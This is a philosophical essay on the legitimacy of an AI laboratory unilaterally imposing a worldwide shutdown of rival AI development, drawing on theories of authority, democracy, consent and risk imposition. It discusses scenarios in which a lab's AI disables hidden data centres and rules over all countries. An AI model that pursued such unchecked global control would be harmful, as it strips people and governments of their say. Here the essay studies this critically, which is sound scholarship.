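Now suppose that the rival's AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and that the laboratory's own AI has a 30% chance of doing so if it imposes the shutdown. The two risks are independent, and a successful shutdown removes the first. Acting therefore raises the chance of extinction from 20% to 30%. But in 14% of cases (0.7 × 0.2), the shutdown succeeds and the rival's AI would have killed everyone, so the laboratory saves everyone even though its decision increased the overall risk.

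Raz's test for legitimacy is whether people are *likely* to do better by obeying. These people were likely to do worse, so the laboratory fails his test, even though it would have been entitled to act in those cases if legitimacy depended only on what happened. The strongest argument from results therefore rests on reliability, which survivors are badly placed to assess because they only see the gambles that succeeded.

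Raz also wrote, in a passage Kirby quotes, that "the legitimacy of an authority must be knowable to its subjects". Otherwise they could not use it to guide themselves. Kirby points out that Raz's work is inconsistent about whether subjects must believe that the authority meets his conditions. If they must, a laboratory that keeps its evidence secret has no authority over anyone who doubts it, however reliable it is. If they needn't, it may have authority even over people with good reason to think it is gambling. Kirby concludes that Raz has to choose. Raz claims that people who defer to an authority still rely on their own judgement about whom to defer to, which requires them to believe that it meets his conditions. But his account of how a government may promote good lives works only if they don't have to believe this. A laboratory that wanted people to accept its authority on their own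 judgement would have to publish enough for outsiders to check, which could be difficult in an emergency.

### Being right and being in charge

David Estlund objects that being correct does not make someone the boss. A passenger may know the best route through a storm, but that doesn't by itself entitle her to take the wheel. Estlund thinks the inference from "she knows best" to "she may rule" is missing a step, because the people she would rule can ask why her knowledge gives her power over them.

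According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Raz replies that this shows only that knowing better is not enough for political authority, though it may still be necessary. The laboratory can add that it is also the only actor able to stop the launch in time. If the captain has collapsed and the ship is heading for rocks, few people would object to the passenger taking the wheel. But they would expect her to give it back once the ship was safe, whereas the laboratory's shutdown has to continue for years. The comparison also depends on everyone on board being able to see the rocks.

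According to the encyclopedia, Ross Mittiga and Fabienne Peter have both asked whether undemocratic decisions could be legitimate when a threat to people's lives is enormous, the evidence about what to do is robust, and the democratic process is failing to deal with the threat. Their examples are climate change and pandemics. The laboratory's evidence about the threat is strong but inconclusive, and in most versions of the case no democratic process has had a chance to fail, because nobody outside knows of the danger. Peter also doubts that superior knowledge can usually justify political power, since the evidence seldom settles a political decision.

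### Equal say

A democrat can object to the laboratory's decision even if it is right. Thomas Christiano argues that only democracy publicly treats people as equals. For Niko Kolodny and Daniel Viehoff, the point of democracy is to avoid subordinating some people to the decisions of others. On their view, a handful of engineers who settle the future of AI have put themselves above everyone else, even if everyone else would have made the same choice. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, similarly argues that good outcomes can't fully explain why democratic decisions bind us.

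Estlund also challenges this view by asking why, if fairness is all that matters, we shouldn't flip a coin, which gives nobody more influence than anyone else. Kolodny and Viehoff can answer that a coin doesn't subordinate anyone, but this leaves them without an obvious objection to deciding the shutdown by a coin flip. Most people would want the procedure to be at least somewhat likely to get the answer right, which would make its legitimacy depend partly on results.

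Richard Arneson and Steven Wall go further and deny that an equal say has any special status. They think an institution's legitimacy depends on how close it comes to an ideal distribution in which people are equal overall, so it can be right to give up some political equality for more equality of other kinds. Their critics answer that an equal say is one of the most important kinds of equality.

The strongest reply to the democrat is that people must be alive to have a say. Suppose the laboratory's AI is much safer than in the previous example and has only a 2% chance of killing everyone. Acting then raises the chance that anyone survives to take part in politics from 80% to 98%. Someone who values participation should care about this, and it seems perverse to protect people's right to vote on the shutdown by accepting a higher risk that they die before the vote.

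This reply refutes the view that the laboratory must always wait, but it depends on the same estimates as the case on the merits, so a laboratory with the 30% system could not use it. It also supports only the interference needed to keep people able to decide. If the laboratory could delay the rival for six months while governments met, the argument would favour the delay over an indefinite worldwide stop. Once people are safe, having saved their lives would not justify the laboratory in continuing to decide for them.

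The principle of equal say also counts against the rival, which is about to impose on everyone a decision they may not survive. If one of the two must go ahead, a democrat can reasonably prefer the one that leaves people able to overrule it later. Both actors still lack the right to decide, even if one is preferable.

### The kindly master

Philip Pettit and others in the republican tradition of political thought define freedom as the absence of domination. A person is dominated if someone else can interfere with her at will, even if they never do. The standard example is a slave with a kindly master. The master may let her do as she likes, but she depends on him staying kind, so she has to keep him in a good mood.

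After the shutdown, every country would be in a similar position. Even if the laboratory readily allowed medical AI and refused only dangerous projects, a health minister who wanted a new system would still have to ask permission, and she would have no remedy if the laboratory's next chief executive were less generous. On the republican view, the laboratory's good behaviour would improve her situation, but she would still not be free.

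A defender of the laboratory can reply that people were not free before it acted. Anyone able to launch a lethal AI already has power over everyone else's lives, and several companies may be in this position. By stopping them all, the laboratory replaces several masters with one, which may well reduce domination overall. Pettit calls a state *just* if the order it imposes promotes freedom from domination for all its citizens, and *legitimate* if it imposes that order in an appropriate way, which requires the people to share equally in controlling it. By extension, the shutdown could be just but illegitimate.

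An agreement among states would also need enforcers, so the defender may say that somebody has to hold power under any arrangement. But the republican objects to power that the people under it can't check, and an inspector who can be sacked, sued and overruled doesn't have that kind of power.

It therefore matters whether the laboratory gives up its power. If it hands the switch to an international body after a year and keeps no way of taking it back, it no longer dominates anyone, and the new body can earn its own legitimacy. The body's origins need not prevent this. David Hume observed that almost all states began in violence. If that disqualified them forever, hardly any state today would be legitimate.

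The handover does not change who made the first decision or who ruled during the year. A promise to hand over power is not a substitute for doing so, because until the handover the laboratory alone decides whether to keep its word. The laboratory can also give up power safely only if a suitable recipient exists, because other developers can start again if it destroys the switch instead of transferring it.

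### Who would have to be included

If participation matters, the citizens of the laboratory's country are the easiest people to consult. But even a unanimous vote in the United States would include only about 4% of humanity. The usual defence of national votes, that a country's laws mostly affect its own people, does not apply to a worldwide shutdown.

The all-affected principle, discussed earlier, would include everyone. Robert Goodin pointed out that we can't give votes only to the people a decision actually affects, because who they are depends on what the voters decide. If a vote against the shutdown leads to a harmless launch, it affects different people from a vote in favour. Goodin therefore argued for a broad version of the principle, which includes everyone who might be affected by any possible outcome.

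Some theorists would instead include everyone who is *subject* to a decision, meaning those it binds or coerces. The shutdown coerces anyone who wants to train a large AI, so under this principle those people would have a claim to take part. But a company that launches a lethal AI gives no orders, so on a strict reading the people it is about to kill would have no claim to a say in the launch, although they could still complain that it endangers them. This seems a good reason to prefer the all-affected principle for risks of this size.

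Future people can't take part under either principle. A government can appoint someone to speak for them, as Wales has done with its Future Generations Commissioner, but they can't instruct or dismiss the commissioner, who has to guess what they would want. In practice, present people can offer them a good result and as many open choices as possible. This gives the argument from results more weight than it would have if everyone affected were alive today. But the launch and the shutdown could both affect people for centuries, so a company can't claim to represent future people just by predicting that they will be rich.

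### A standard for global institutions

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, look for a middle course between requiring a vote of all humanity, which is not going to happen soon, and trusting whoever gets good results. They write about bodies like the World Trade Organization and the UN Security Council, and they define legitimacy as the right to rule. This includes giving people a reason to comply with a rule that doesn't depend on whether they like its content, much as a club member has reason to follow the club's rules because she agreed to them.

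They reject three simpler standards. The consent of all states would give tyrannies a veto, and a government that abuses its people has no legitimacy to pass on. Consent by democratic states is better, but weak democracies often can't afford to refuse, and strong ones tend to neglect foreigners. Global democracy would require a worldwide political structure and a public used to debating common problems, and neither exists. In place of these, Buchanan and Keohane propose what they call the Complex Standard:

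- Democratic states that respect their citizens' rights should give their continuing consent. Without it, there is a strong presumption that the institution is illegitimate, though one or two holdouts don't matter.
- The institution should not persist in violating the least controversial human rights. It should provide benefits that people can't otherwise get, and there should be no feasible alternative that is significantly better. Its conduct should match its own stated procedures and goals.
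- It should give outsiders the information they need to check all this, and let them challenge its goals and the terms on which it answers for its actions.

The last requirement serves much of the purpose that elections serve in a state. Buchanan and Keohane compare a secretive institution to a used-car dealer who won't let a mechanic look at the car. The refusal gives the buyer reason to suspect a fault without having found one.

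The laboratory could do well on benefits, and perhaps on human rights, since we assumed that its shutdown injures nobody. But no democratic state has consented to the shutdown, and no outsider can challenge the laboratory when it acts. Its claim to provide a unique benefit would also weaken if governments became able to run the shutdown themselves.

The laboratory's best claim to legitimacy rests on an exception that Buchanan and Keohane allow. An institution that falls short on one or two of the conditions in the second group might still be legitimate if no other arrangement is feasible, if having no institution would be grim enough, and if it has the means and the will to correct the fault. A laboratory facing a threat of human extinction can claim the first two. But it falls short mainly on consent and openness, which the exception does not cover. One could argue for extending the exception,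 since Buchanan and Keohane treat democratic consent as a presumption too. Even then, the laboratory would have to work to correct the fault by bringing others in as fast as it can.

They also warn against "duty dumping", the assumption that an institution has a duty just because it has the resources and nobody else is acting. The same caution seems to apply to rights. Being the only one able to stop the rival does not show that the laboratory has the right to make the decision.

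The Complex Standard may be too lenient for this case. Buchanan and Keohane ask less of global institutions than philosophers usually ask of states, partly because global institutions generally don't wield coercive power. A worldwide shutdown is entirely coercive, so whoever runs it, whether a laboratory or an international body, should presumably have to meet a higher standard.

An international body could still come much closer than the laboratory. Lefkowitz (2016) also accepts in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* that international institutions can have some legitimacy because of the good they do, even if they are neither democratic nor the product of a free and fair agreement. A ban on dangerous AI could meet Buchanan and Keohane's standard without China's consent, since China is not a democracy, but it could hardly work without China's cooperation.

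### Predicting what people would say

A laboratory with a very capable AI might hope to avoid the problem by predicting the result of a vote. Suppose its system models every adult on Earth and forecasts that 80% would support the shutdown after hearing the evidence. This refines the imagined vote, and if the forecast is accurate, a real vote may at first seem to add little.

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that prediction can't replace participation. The paper is about designing AI systems that have to operate among people and other AIs. It doesn't discuss pivotal acts, but both of its arguments apply to them. The first is that the predictions will be unreliable. Nobody has data on how the world responds to something that has never happened, people change their behaviour when they learn that someone is predicting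 it, and there are too many possible interactions to model.

Their other argument is meant to hold even if the prediction is perfect. Open procedures let the people affected contribute what they know, contest the outcome and demand reasons. People also form their preferences partly by arguing with each other, so a system that acts on their current preferences may shape them instead of serving them. A perfect forecast would already account for what people know and how they would change their minds, which weakens these points somewhat, but it would not let anyone contest the outcome. If the laboratory correctly predicts that 80% of people would say yes, more than a billion adults would have said no and had no chance to refuse.

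Trivedi and colleagues treat legitimacy as a requirement that any solution must meet, not as one value to weigh against efficiency. That is reasonable for hiring software or prices. They don't try to show that it holds when the alternative is extinction, and the reply that dead people have no say applies here too.

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, reaches a similar conclusion about legitimacy in Weber's sense. He argues that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a legitimacy crisis, because people also care about who makes the rules and whether they can challenge them. His main evidence is social media, which gave far more people a chance to be heard, yet the public still asked why a few firms should control what everyone sees. Meta responded by creating an Oversight Board to review its content decisions. Abiri thinks the board can make Meta's use of its power more acceptable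 but can't justify Meta having that power. A review board at the laboratory would have the same limitation.

Both papers warn that people resist or evade arrangements they regard as illegitimate. For a shutdown that must last for years, this practical problem could matter as much as the moral objection, since every government that resented the laboratory would have a motive to build chips in secret. But the problem is smaller the more powerful the laboratory is. If its AI can find and disable every hidden data centre, resentment won't end the shutdown, and people will have no practical way left to refuse it.

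## Tacit, hypothetical and retrospective consent

The laboratory would most easily gain the right to impose the shutdown if everyone gave it permission. Consent can make an otherwise wrong act permissible. A surgeon who cuts open a willing patient would be committing a serious crime if the patient had refused. The laboratory can't get ordinary consent from humanity in a few weeks, so it needs to know whether some substitute would be enough.

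Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, describes consent as giving someone else a special right to act where normally only the consenter may act, and taking on a duty not to interfere. The consenter must know what she is doing, intend it and do it voluntarily, so agreeing under a direct threat of serious violence doesn't count. She must also express her consent in a way that fits the context, by words, a gesture or silence.

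Consent is different from approval. *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation* notes that a person can consent to something she dislikes, for instance because she is embarrassed to be the only objector. She can also like a plan without permitting anyone to carry it out, so even a favourable opinion poll would not amount to consent.

### Why everyone can't have a veto

The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke based government on consent, but he thought unanimous agreement was "next to impossible ever to be had". He argued in the *Second Treatise of Government* that illness and business keep people away from assemblies, and that those who attend disagree.

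If all eight billion people had a veto, every decision would become a spoiler case. Suppose the shutdown is a good idea and each person would wrongly refuse it only one time in a billion. The probability that at least one person refuses is still

1 − (1 − 0.000000001)^8,000,000,000 ≈ 99.97%.

For the shutdown to have even a 50% chance of passing, each person's error rate would have to be about one in 11.5 billion. Infants couldn't agree to anything.

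A universal veto would also forbid the rival's launch, but the rival has not accepted that rule, so in practice the veto would restrain only actors scrupulous enough to respect it.

Locke proposed that people agree unanimously once, when they form a community, and let the majority decide after that. Simmons points out that this is awkward for a theory on which people can acquire political obligations only by personal consent. A majority can bind the people it outvotes only if they agreed beforehand to accept its decisions, and humanity has never made such an agreement. So even if a worldwide referendum approved the shutdown, those who voted against it would not have consented to it.

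### Silence, residence and using a chatbot

Few people have ever expressly agreed to their government's authority. Locke thought that people agree tacitly by owning land in a country, lodging there for a week or just travelling on its roads. But he also thought that their obligation to obey its government ends when they leave, and that they are then free to help found a new community on any unoccupied land they can find.

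Hume replied in *Of the Original Contract* that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages has no real choice about leaving his country. He compared the peasant to a man who was carried onto a ship asleep and would drown if he jumped off. Staying aboard does not show that the man freely accepts the captain's authority. Hume also thought that a person can consent tacitly only if he believes that the matter depends on his choice.

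A worldwide shutdown fails even Locke's easier test, because it leaves nowhere to go, and so does the launch of a lethal AI.

Simmons accepts that silence can be consent, and gives an ordinary example. A chairman tells his board that the next compulsory meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday, and asks whether anyone objects. Nobody speaks, so they have all consented. Simmons thinks this works only under five conditions:

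- People know that the situation calls for their consent.
- They have a reasonable time to object and know how to do it.
- They know when that time ends.
- Objecting is reasonably easy.
- Objecting won't have extremely harmful consequences for them.

A chairman who required objectors to cut off an arm, or to resign and lose their benefits, would violate the last two conditions. Nervousness about speaking up would not alone make silence invalid as consent.

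Suppose an AI company claims that people have accepted its plans by using its products. A woman who writes letters with its chatbot has agreed to use a service. Nobody asked her whether the company may build superintelligence, or told her how and by when she could object. If her employer requires her to use the chatbot, she may lose her job if she refuses.

Raz's definition of consent is looser than Simmons's, but it doesn't help the company much. *Joseph Raz's criticisms of Simmons' definition of consent* gives his example of someone who enters a park after receiving notice that all visitors must follow certain rules. She may only want to enjoy herself, without intending to take on an obligation. Raz thinks she still consents if she believes that entering will create one and that others will understand it that way. The letter writer has no such belief about superintelligence. The company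 could mention superintelligence in its terms of service, but a user who read and accepted them could consent only to the risk to herself, and people who had never used AI would face the same risk.

The company might argue instead that people who enjoy the benefits of AI owe something in return. Simmons allows that some acts can bind a person as if she had consented. Someone who joins a baseball game, for example, may have to accept the umpire's decisions. By the same reasoning, AI users may have to pay their bills and follow reasonable rules. But it is hard to see how using AI to write letters more easily could oblige them to accept a risk of extinction.

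A company might also point out that most people aren't protesting. Cíbik (2022), in *Tacit Consent and Political Legitimacy*, defends a similar argument, defining tacit consent as the absence of active dissent. Cíbik says elsewhere, in explaining why protests work, that the powerful feel their power slipping away when many people turn from tacit consent to active dissent, even though the law hasn't changed. This view of consent is plausible for a government whose citizens know what it is doing and can safely march against it.

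But the political theorist Michael Freeden observes in Review of Democracy's *Listening for Silences* (2023) that silence can also mean that people are holding back or quietly resentful. Someone who has never heard of a company's plans expresses no opinion of them by not protesting. *Locke, Simmons, and Consent* (Davis, 2017) defends Locke by treating tacit consent as a reasonable presumption of actual consent, which evidence can rebut. That presumption seems to be the most a company could claim from a lack of protest, and good evidence that people objected would defeat it.

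The laboratory can't claim even that much, because nobody could have protested against a secret plan. People's silence would have meant more if the laboratory had announced the plan, set a deadline and given everyone an easy way to object. But anyone who objected would not have consented, and some of the world's eight billion people would certainly have objected.

### What people would agree to

The laboratory may say that people would have agreed if it had been able to ask them. Two well-known theories of justice and morality use a form of hypothetical agreement. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls asks what principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own talents, social position or beliefs. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon asks whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle that permits the act.

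Both seem promising for the laboratory. People who didn't know whether they would be AI investors, hospital patients or farmers would presumably want somebody to prevent their extinction. A patient who loses a possible treatment has a serious complaint about the shutdown, but everyone would have a complaint at least as serious about being left to die.

Scanlon's test is harder to pass, though, because it applies to principles for everyone's general use. People would find it difficult to reject a principle that allowed a laboratory to stop all other AI work when this really would save humanity, but a laboratory can only act on what it *believes* will save humanity. In practice, it would follow a principle that also permits sincere laboratories to act when they are wrong. The unilateralist's curse makes such mistakes more likely when several laboratories can act. People could reasonably reject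 that principle and insist on one that required outside checks.

Ronald Dworkin, in *The Original Position* (1973), makes a more basic objection, that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". Suppose two people playing poker discover mid-hand that a card is missing. One wants to abandon the hand, but the other refuses because he is about to win. He would surely have agreed to abandon such hands if someone had raised the matter before the game. But this only draws attention to the fairness of abandoning the hand. It doesn't mean he made an agreement and is now breaking it.

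In another of Dworkin's examples, a man would have sold his painting for $100 on Monday, but on Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. It would be unfair to make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday. Similarly, if people would have accepted a shutdown last year but have since seen evidence that the rival's AI is safe, the laboratory can't hold them to the answer they would have given then.

Dworkin did not object to all hypothetical reasoning. Clayton (2015), in *Rawls and Dworkin on hypothetical reasoning*, notes that both philosophers used it in their theories of justice. Dworkin also quotes Rawls's explanation that the imaginary choice expresses conditions we already accept, and so helps us see what follows from them. Such reasoning could help the laboratory explain why the shutdown is justified, but it would not show that anyone had authorized the shutdown.

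### The unconscious patient

There are cases where it seems to matter a great deal what someone would have said. A doctor may give a blood transfusion to an unconscious patient who will otherwise die, apparently because the patient would agree if she were awake. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, sets out an argument that this appearance is misleading:

1. The transfusion is permissible because the patient would consent to it.
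2. She would consent for certain reasons, such as wanting to live.
3. If A holds because of B, and B holds because of C, then A holds because of C.
4. So the transfusion is permissible because of her reasons.
5. So her hypothetical consent does no work in justifying it.

Enoch accepts for the sake of argument everything except the last step. He offers an analogy from chemistry. Substances with different physical structures can dissolve in water, and sometimes a substance's solubility best explains what happens to an organism, whatever structure makes it soluble. Similarly, the patient might consent because she fears death, loves life, obeys doctors or wants to finish a philosophy paper. If the transfusion would be permissible in each of these cases, what matters is the fact that she would consent, whatever her reason.

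This defence is weaker when we ask what people would agree to if they were *rational*. To answer that, we usually have to decide which reasons are good ones, so those reasons, rather than the hypothetical consent, may be what justifies the action after all. A laboratory that says every rational person would support the shutdown may only be repeating that it thinks the shutdown is right.

Enoch then asks why actual consent matters. Imaginary water is useless to a thirsty person because it can't quench her thirst, and hypothetical consent is useful only if it can serve some purpose that actual consent serves. He distinguishes two values that consent can protect, *sovereignty* (having the final say over matters that are yours to decide) and *nonalienation* (living in accordance with your own deepest commitments). He argues that hypothetical consent can help with nonalienation but not with sovereignty.

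Suppose two unconscious patients would both refuse a transfusion if they were awake. One is afraid of needles and wishes he weren't. The other is a Christian Scientist whose religion is central to who she is. Enoch thinks treating the frightened man is permissible, but treating the Christian Scientist is at least more troubling because it would violate a commitment she identifies with.

If Enoch is right, hypothetical consent could answer only part of the complaint against the laboratory. It could perhaps show that the shutdown fits people's deepest commitments, since nearly everyone wants their family and friends to survive, but it could not show that people had kept the final say.

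Humanity also differs from the unconscious patient in ways that weaken the analogy:

- People are awake. The laboratory could tell at least some of them about the danger, and the main obstacles are the shortage of time and its own secrecy.
- They disagree. A doctor can treat one patient and respect another's refusal, but the laboratory can't shut down AI only for those who would want it to.
- The doctor's decision mainly affects the patient, who can make her own medical decisions once she wakes up. The laboratory would go on deciding for everyone for years.

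Another of Enoch's examples fits the laboratory better. A man is about to cross a bridge that he doesn't know is unsafe. You can't warn him because you don't share a language and the interpreter hasn't arrived, so you hold him back by force. He is awake and resisting, but holding him back may still be permissible because he would have changed his plans if he had known the bridge was unsafe.

The laboratory has a fairly good claim to this sort of permission if it really has no time to explain. But you should let go of the man when the interpreter arrives, or at least once the man understands the danger. So the example, like the earlier argument about keeping people alive to have a say, supports only a delay, not years of enforcement against people who have heard the evidence and still disagree.

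### Refusals that don't count

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), Estlund proposes another way to do without actual consent, which he calls *normative consent*. Most people accept that consent obtained by threats is void. Estlund argues that a refusal can be void too. If it would be wrong for you to refuse to accept someone's authority, your refusal has no effect, and that person has authority over you as if you had agreed. In his example, a flight attendant directs passengers to help the injured after a plane crash. A passenger who refuses to take orders from her still has a duty to obey.

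The laboratory could argue as follows:

1. Everyone has a duty to accept the authority needed to prevent human extinction.
2. The laboratory's authority over AI training is needed to prevent it.
3. So it would be wrong to refuse that authority.
4. Wrongful refusals of authority are void.
5. So the laboratory has authority over AI training, whether or not people accept it.

The second premise is the most doubtful. A government might accept that somebody has to stop the launch and still refuse to let this laboratory do it, because it distrusts the laboratory's AI or would rather have an international body in charge. That refusal doesn't seem wrong unless the laboratory is the only actor who can stop the launch in time. Even then, like the passenger who takes the ship's wheel, the laboratory would have to give up control once someone better placed could take over.

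The fourth premise isn't true of refusals in general. Enoch points out that when someone refuses sex, no claim about what she would have said under other conditions can make it permissible. It might be selfish to refuse to give blood to a dying brother, but that wouldn't entitle a doctor to take it by force. These examples don't refute Estlund's argument, which is about authority, but they matter here because the laboratory wants to disable people's computers as well as give them orders. Enoch also thinks normative consent is especially vulnerable to the objection that the underlying reasons provide all of the justification. If refusing is wrong because the shutdown would save everyone, then the laboratory's case seems to rest on the lives saved rather than on consent.

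The rival could similarly argue that superintelligence would cure diseases that kill millions, so people are wrong to refuse the launch and their refusal is void. To decide between the two arguments, we would have to know which is right about the danger.

### Approval after the event

People who act without permission often expect others to thank them later. In "Paternalism" (1972), the philosopher Gerald Dworkin suggested that parents who restrict their children are betting that the children will eventually see the wisdom of the restrictions. This is a reasonable way to think about raising children, who are still learning to judge for themselves, but it is less suitable for a laboratory dealing with adults and their governments.

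Later opinions are also a poor guide to whether an act was permissible when someone did it. Ronald Dworkin imagines a doctor who gives a transfusion to an unconscious man who would have agreed to it. The man later has a religious conversion and condemns the doctor. Dworkin thinks the man's inclination at the time still helps justify the transfusion. It seems to follow that later gratitude can't by itself make up for ignoring what someone wanted at the time. Enoch says that even if the Christian Scientist turned out to be perfectly happy about her transfusion, there would still have been a special objection to giving it.

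An act can also cause people to approve of it afterwards. Rawls imagines a psychological process that converts people to a different religion against their wishes, after which they sincerely accept their new beliefs. We may not do this to anyone, however content they are afterwards. *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (Enoch 2020) discusses a less extreme version of the problem, in which people adapt their preferences to the options they have.

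This can happen without the laboratory brainwashing anyone. Hume observed that people come to regard a family of usurpers as their lawful rulers once enough time has passed. They then consent willingly, but only because they think long possession of power has already given the ruler a right to it. Someone who grew up under the shutdown might support it for the same reason.

Those who lost most may not be alive to give an opinion. If the laboratory's AI kills everyone, nobody is left to disapprove. Fewer deaths can still turn minority support into a majority. Suppose that 48 out of every 100 people favour the shutdown and 52 oppose it, and that ten of the opponents die waiting for treatments that AI would have found. If nobody changes their mind, 48 of the remaining 90 people, or 53%, approve.

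The laboratory also has to decide before it knows whether approval will come, so it can only rely on a forecast, which is again an appeal to hypothetical consent. The curse affects these forecasts as it does other estimates, and the rival presumably expects approval too.

Later approval can still authorize an action's continuation if people are free to withhold it. The English lacked that freedom in the Revolution of 1688, as Hume described it. A majority of seven hundred men changed the royal succession for nearly ten million people. Hume thought most of the ten million willingly went along with it, but they had been given no choice in the matter, and anyone who refused to submit to the new sovereign faced punishment. If the laboratory told people what it had done and gave them the power to end the shutdown, a vote to keep it would authorize the shutdown from then on. People could also forgive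 the laboratory for having acted, but that would not mean they had given it permission.

### People who do not exist yet

Even if everyone alive today agreed to the shutdown, their consent would not cover their descendants. Locke wrote that a man can't bind his children by any agreement. His one exception was that a father could leave land to his son on condition that the son joined the community it belonged to. That exception doesn't extend to the shutdown, because it relies on the son being able to refuse the land, and descendants can't refuse the world they inherit.

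Hume added that human generations overlap, unlike those of silkworms and butterflies, so a new generation never gets to choose its government afresh. He concluded that newcomers should mostly conform to existing institutions for the sake of stability, which is an argument from good results rather than from consent.

The shutdown would also affect who is born, because it would change where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. A child conceived even a month later would be a different person. After a few generations, probably nobody alive would have existed without the shutdown. Derek Parfit called this difficulty the non-identity problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

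Future people's approval is nearly worthless as evidence because the action they are judging affects which people come to exist. A woman born a century after the shutdown may be glad it happened because she would not otherwise exist, but she would have the same reason to be glad of most past wars. The people who would have lived if AI development had continued will never exist to object. Approval of a harmless launch is equally weak evidence, since its beneficiaries would owe their existence to it, and after a lethal launch there would be no future people to ask.

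We can't solve this by asking what future people would agree to now, because the answer may depend on which people we have in mind. We can still protect interests that any of them would have, as the previous section suggested, but doing so doesn't give us anyone's consent.

### What each kind of consent could license

| Kind of consent | What it would require in the shutdown case | What it could license |
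|---|---|---|
| Actual | Everyone knowingly and freely agrees | The shutdown on the agreed terms, for people now alive |
| Tacit | A public plan, a deadline and a safe, easy way to object | The same, but only for people who knew of the plan and stayed silent |
| Hypothetical | Good evidence that people would agree because of their own deep commitments | Delaying the launch until people can decide for themselves |
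| Normative | Proof that it would be wrong to refuse this laboratory's authority | At most, temporary authority until someone better placed can take over |
| Retrospective | Free and informed approval, with the power to end the shutdown | Continuing the shutdown from then on, but not the original decision |
| Future people's | Agreement from people who do not exist yet | Nothing, though their interests still count |

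## Building AGI as a risk imposed without consent

AGI builders don't intend to kill anyone, but at worst they take a chance of killing everyone. Exposing others to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs, is called risk imposition. People impose much smaller risks of death on each other every day without asking. A woman who drives to work, for example, slightly raises the probability that a stranger in her town will die. If she doesn't need the stranger's consent, AGI builders can ask why they need consent from anyone.

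One possible rule forbids every risk that the people exposed to it haven't accepted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) points out that this would give each resident of a town a veto over every driver, so hardly anyone could drive. The opposite rule allows any risk with a good expected result. If we must expose either one person to a 90% chance of death or a hundred people to a 1% chance each, this rule requires us to sacrifice the one person, because the expected number of deaths is 0.9 rather than 1. It also leaves no room for special caution about large disasters. Under this rule, a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die is better than a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies, because the expected number of deaths is half as large.

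The philosopher Robert Nozick pointed out that allowing only risks below some fixed probability fits badly with the idea of rights. Stealing even a penny violates someone's rights, and if no harm is too small to count, it is hard to see why a probability of harm should be too small to count.

### Compensation and fair exchange

Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) asks why we shouldn't let people do what they like to each other as long as they pay for the damage. One of his answers is the fear this would cause. A man who hears that somebody received $2,000 for a broken arm may think that person lucky. If a stranger then tells him "I may break your arm next month, and I'll pay you $2,000 if I do", he will spend the month in dread. If the stranger pays only the people he injures, those he frightened but never attacked get nothing. Nozick adds that no payment can make up for some injuries,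 and that such a system uses people as means.

He doesn't conclude that we should forbid everything people haven't agreed to. It may be impossible to find the victims beforehand, or negotiating with them may cost more than the act is worth. In such cases, he notes, the most efficient policy for acts that nobody fears is to let people go ahead and compensate the victims afterwards.

Nozick allows some acts without prior consent when negotiating with everyone affected is impractical, provided that people don't fear the act and the victims are compensated. A builder can't negotiate with eight billion people, but people do fear extinction, and afterwards nobody would be left to pay or be paid. The builder could pay in advance, perhaps by giving everyone shares in the company before the launch. Nozick distinguishes *full* compensation, which is just enough to leave the victim glad it happened,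 from *market* compensation, the price she would have got by bargaining beforehand. Some people would refuse any price for a one in ten chance that their children die, so no payment could give them market compensation.

In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) and later work, Sven Ove Hansson starts from a right not to have other people put us at risk, though other considerations can sometimes override it. Driving is acceptable because it is an exchange in which each of us may slightly endanger the other. Because people in modern societies impose very different risks on each other, Hansson judges the whole system of risks, which must be equitable and work to the advantage of the person at risk.

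This explains why the driver may drive, and it gives the builder a standard to meet. A farmer in Kenya gets no matching permission to endanger the builder's staff, but she could receive benefits in exchange, such as better medicine. The builder would have to show that these benefits will reach her and are worth the risk to her. A forecast that the world economy will grow is not enough, because she may get none of the growth.

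### Whether a risk wrongs the people it doesn't hurt

Suppose a company launches a superintelligence that has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and no one is harmed. People may still have a complaint against the company. Oberdiek (2012) argues in *The Moral Significance of Risking* that imposing a risk can itself set back a person's interest in autonomy, even if it affects neither her body nor her peace of mind. Someone who lays traps where I might walk reduces the paths open to me, whether or not I step in one, and Oberdiek thinks imposing a risk limits a person's options in a similar way. On this view, a drunk driver who narrowly misses a pedestrian has wronged her. Not every risk sets back a person's autonomy, since a trap in a remote forest takes no options from someone who lives in a city, and imposing a risk that does may still be justified.

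The legal scholar Anthony Sebok, reviewing the article in *Are Risks Wrong?* (Jotwell, 2013), thinks Oberdiek asks a good question but doubts this answer. Someone might point a revolver with one of its six chambers loaded at you while you eat dinner, and pull the trigger. If it doesn't fire and you never find out, your options are the same after dinner as before, so Sebok can't see how you lost any autonomy.

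Sebok's objection is strong against the idea of lost options, but most people would still say that the gunman had treated you outrageously. An AGI builder can't rely on the objection anyway, because people already know about the danger from AI, and some may be changing their plans in response. If AI does cause extinction, nobody will be left to complain, so a complaint about extinction is useful only beforehand.

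### Judging the gamble before or after the event

Scanlon's test of reasonable rejection gives different answers depending on when we apply it. Imagine a disease that will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them. One vaccine saves them all but paralyses one of each child's legs. Another leaves 999 of every thousand children healthy, but the remaining child dies.

In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) defends an *ex ante* view, which compares people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. The second vaccine gives each child a 99.9% chance of perfect health, and if that is the better prospect for every child, nobody has a good reason to reject it. On an *ex post* view, which compares what actually happens to people, we should choose the first vaccine, because about a thousand children will die with the second and each of them has a worse complaint than a child with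 a paralysed leg.

Both views have awkward results. If a doctor learned which thousand children would die, the *ex ante* view would then forbid the second vaccine, even though the number of deaths would be the same. The *ex post* view has trouble allowing useful activities like air travel, because someone will almost certainly die eventually.

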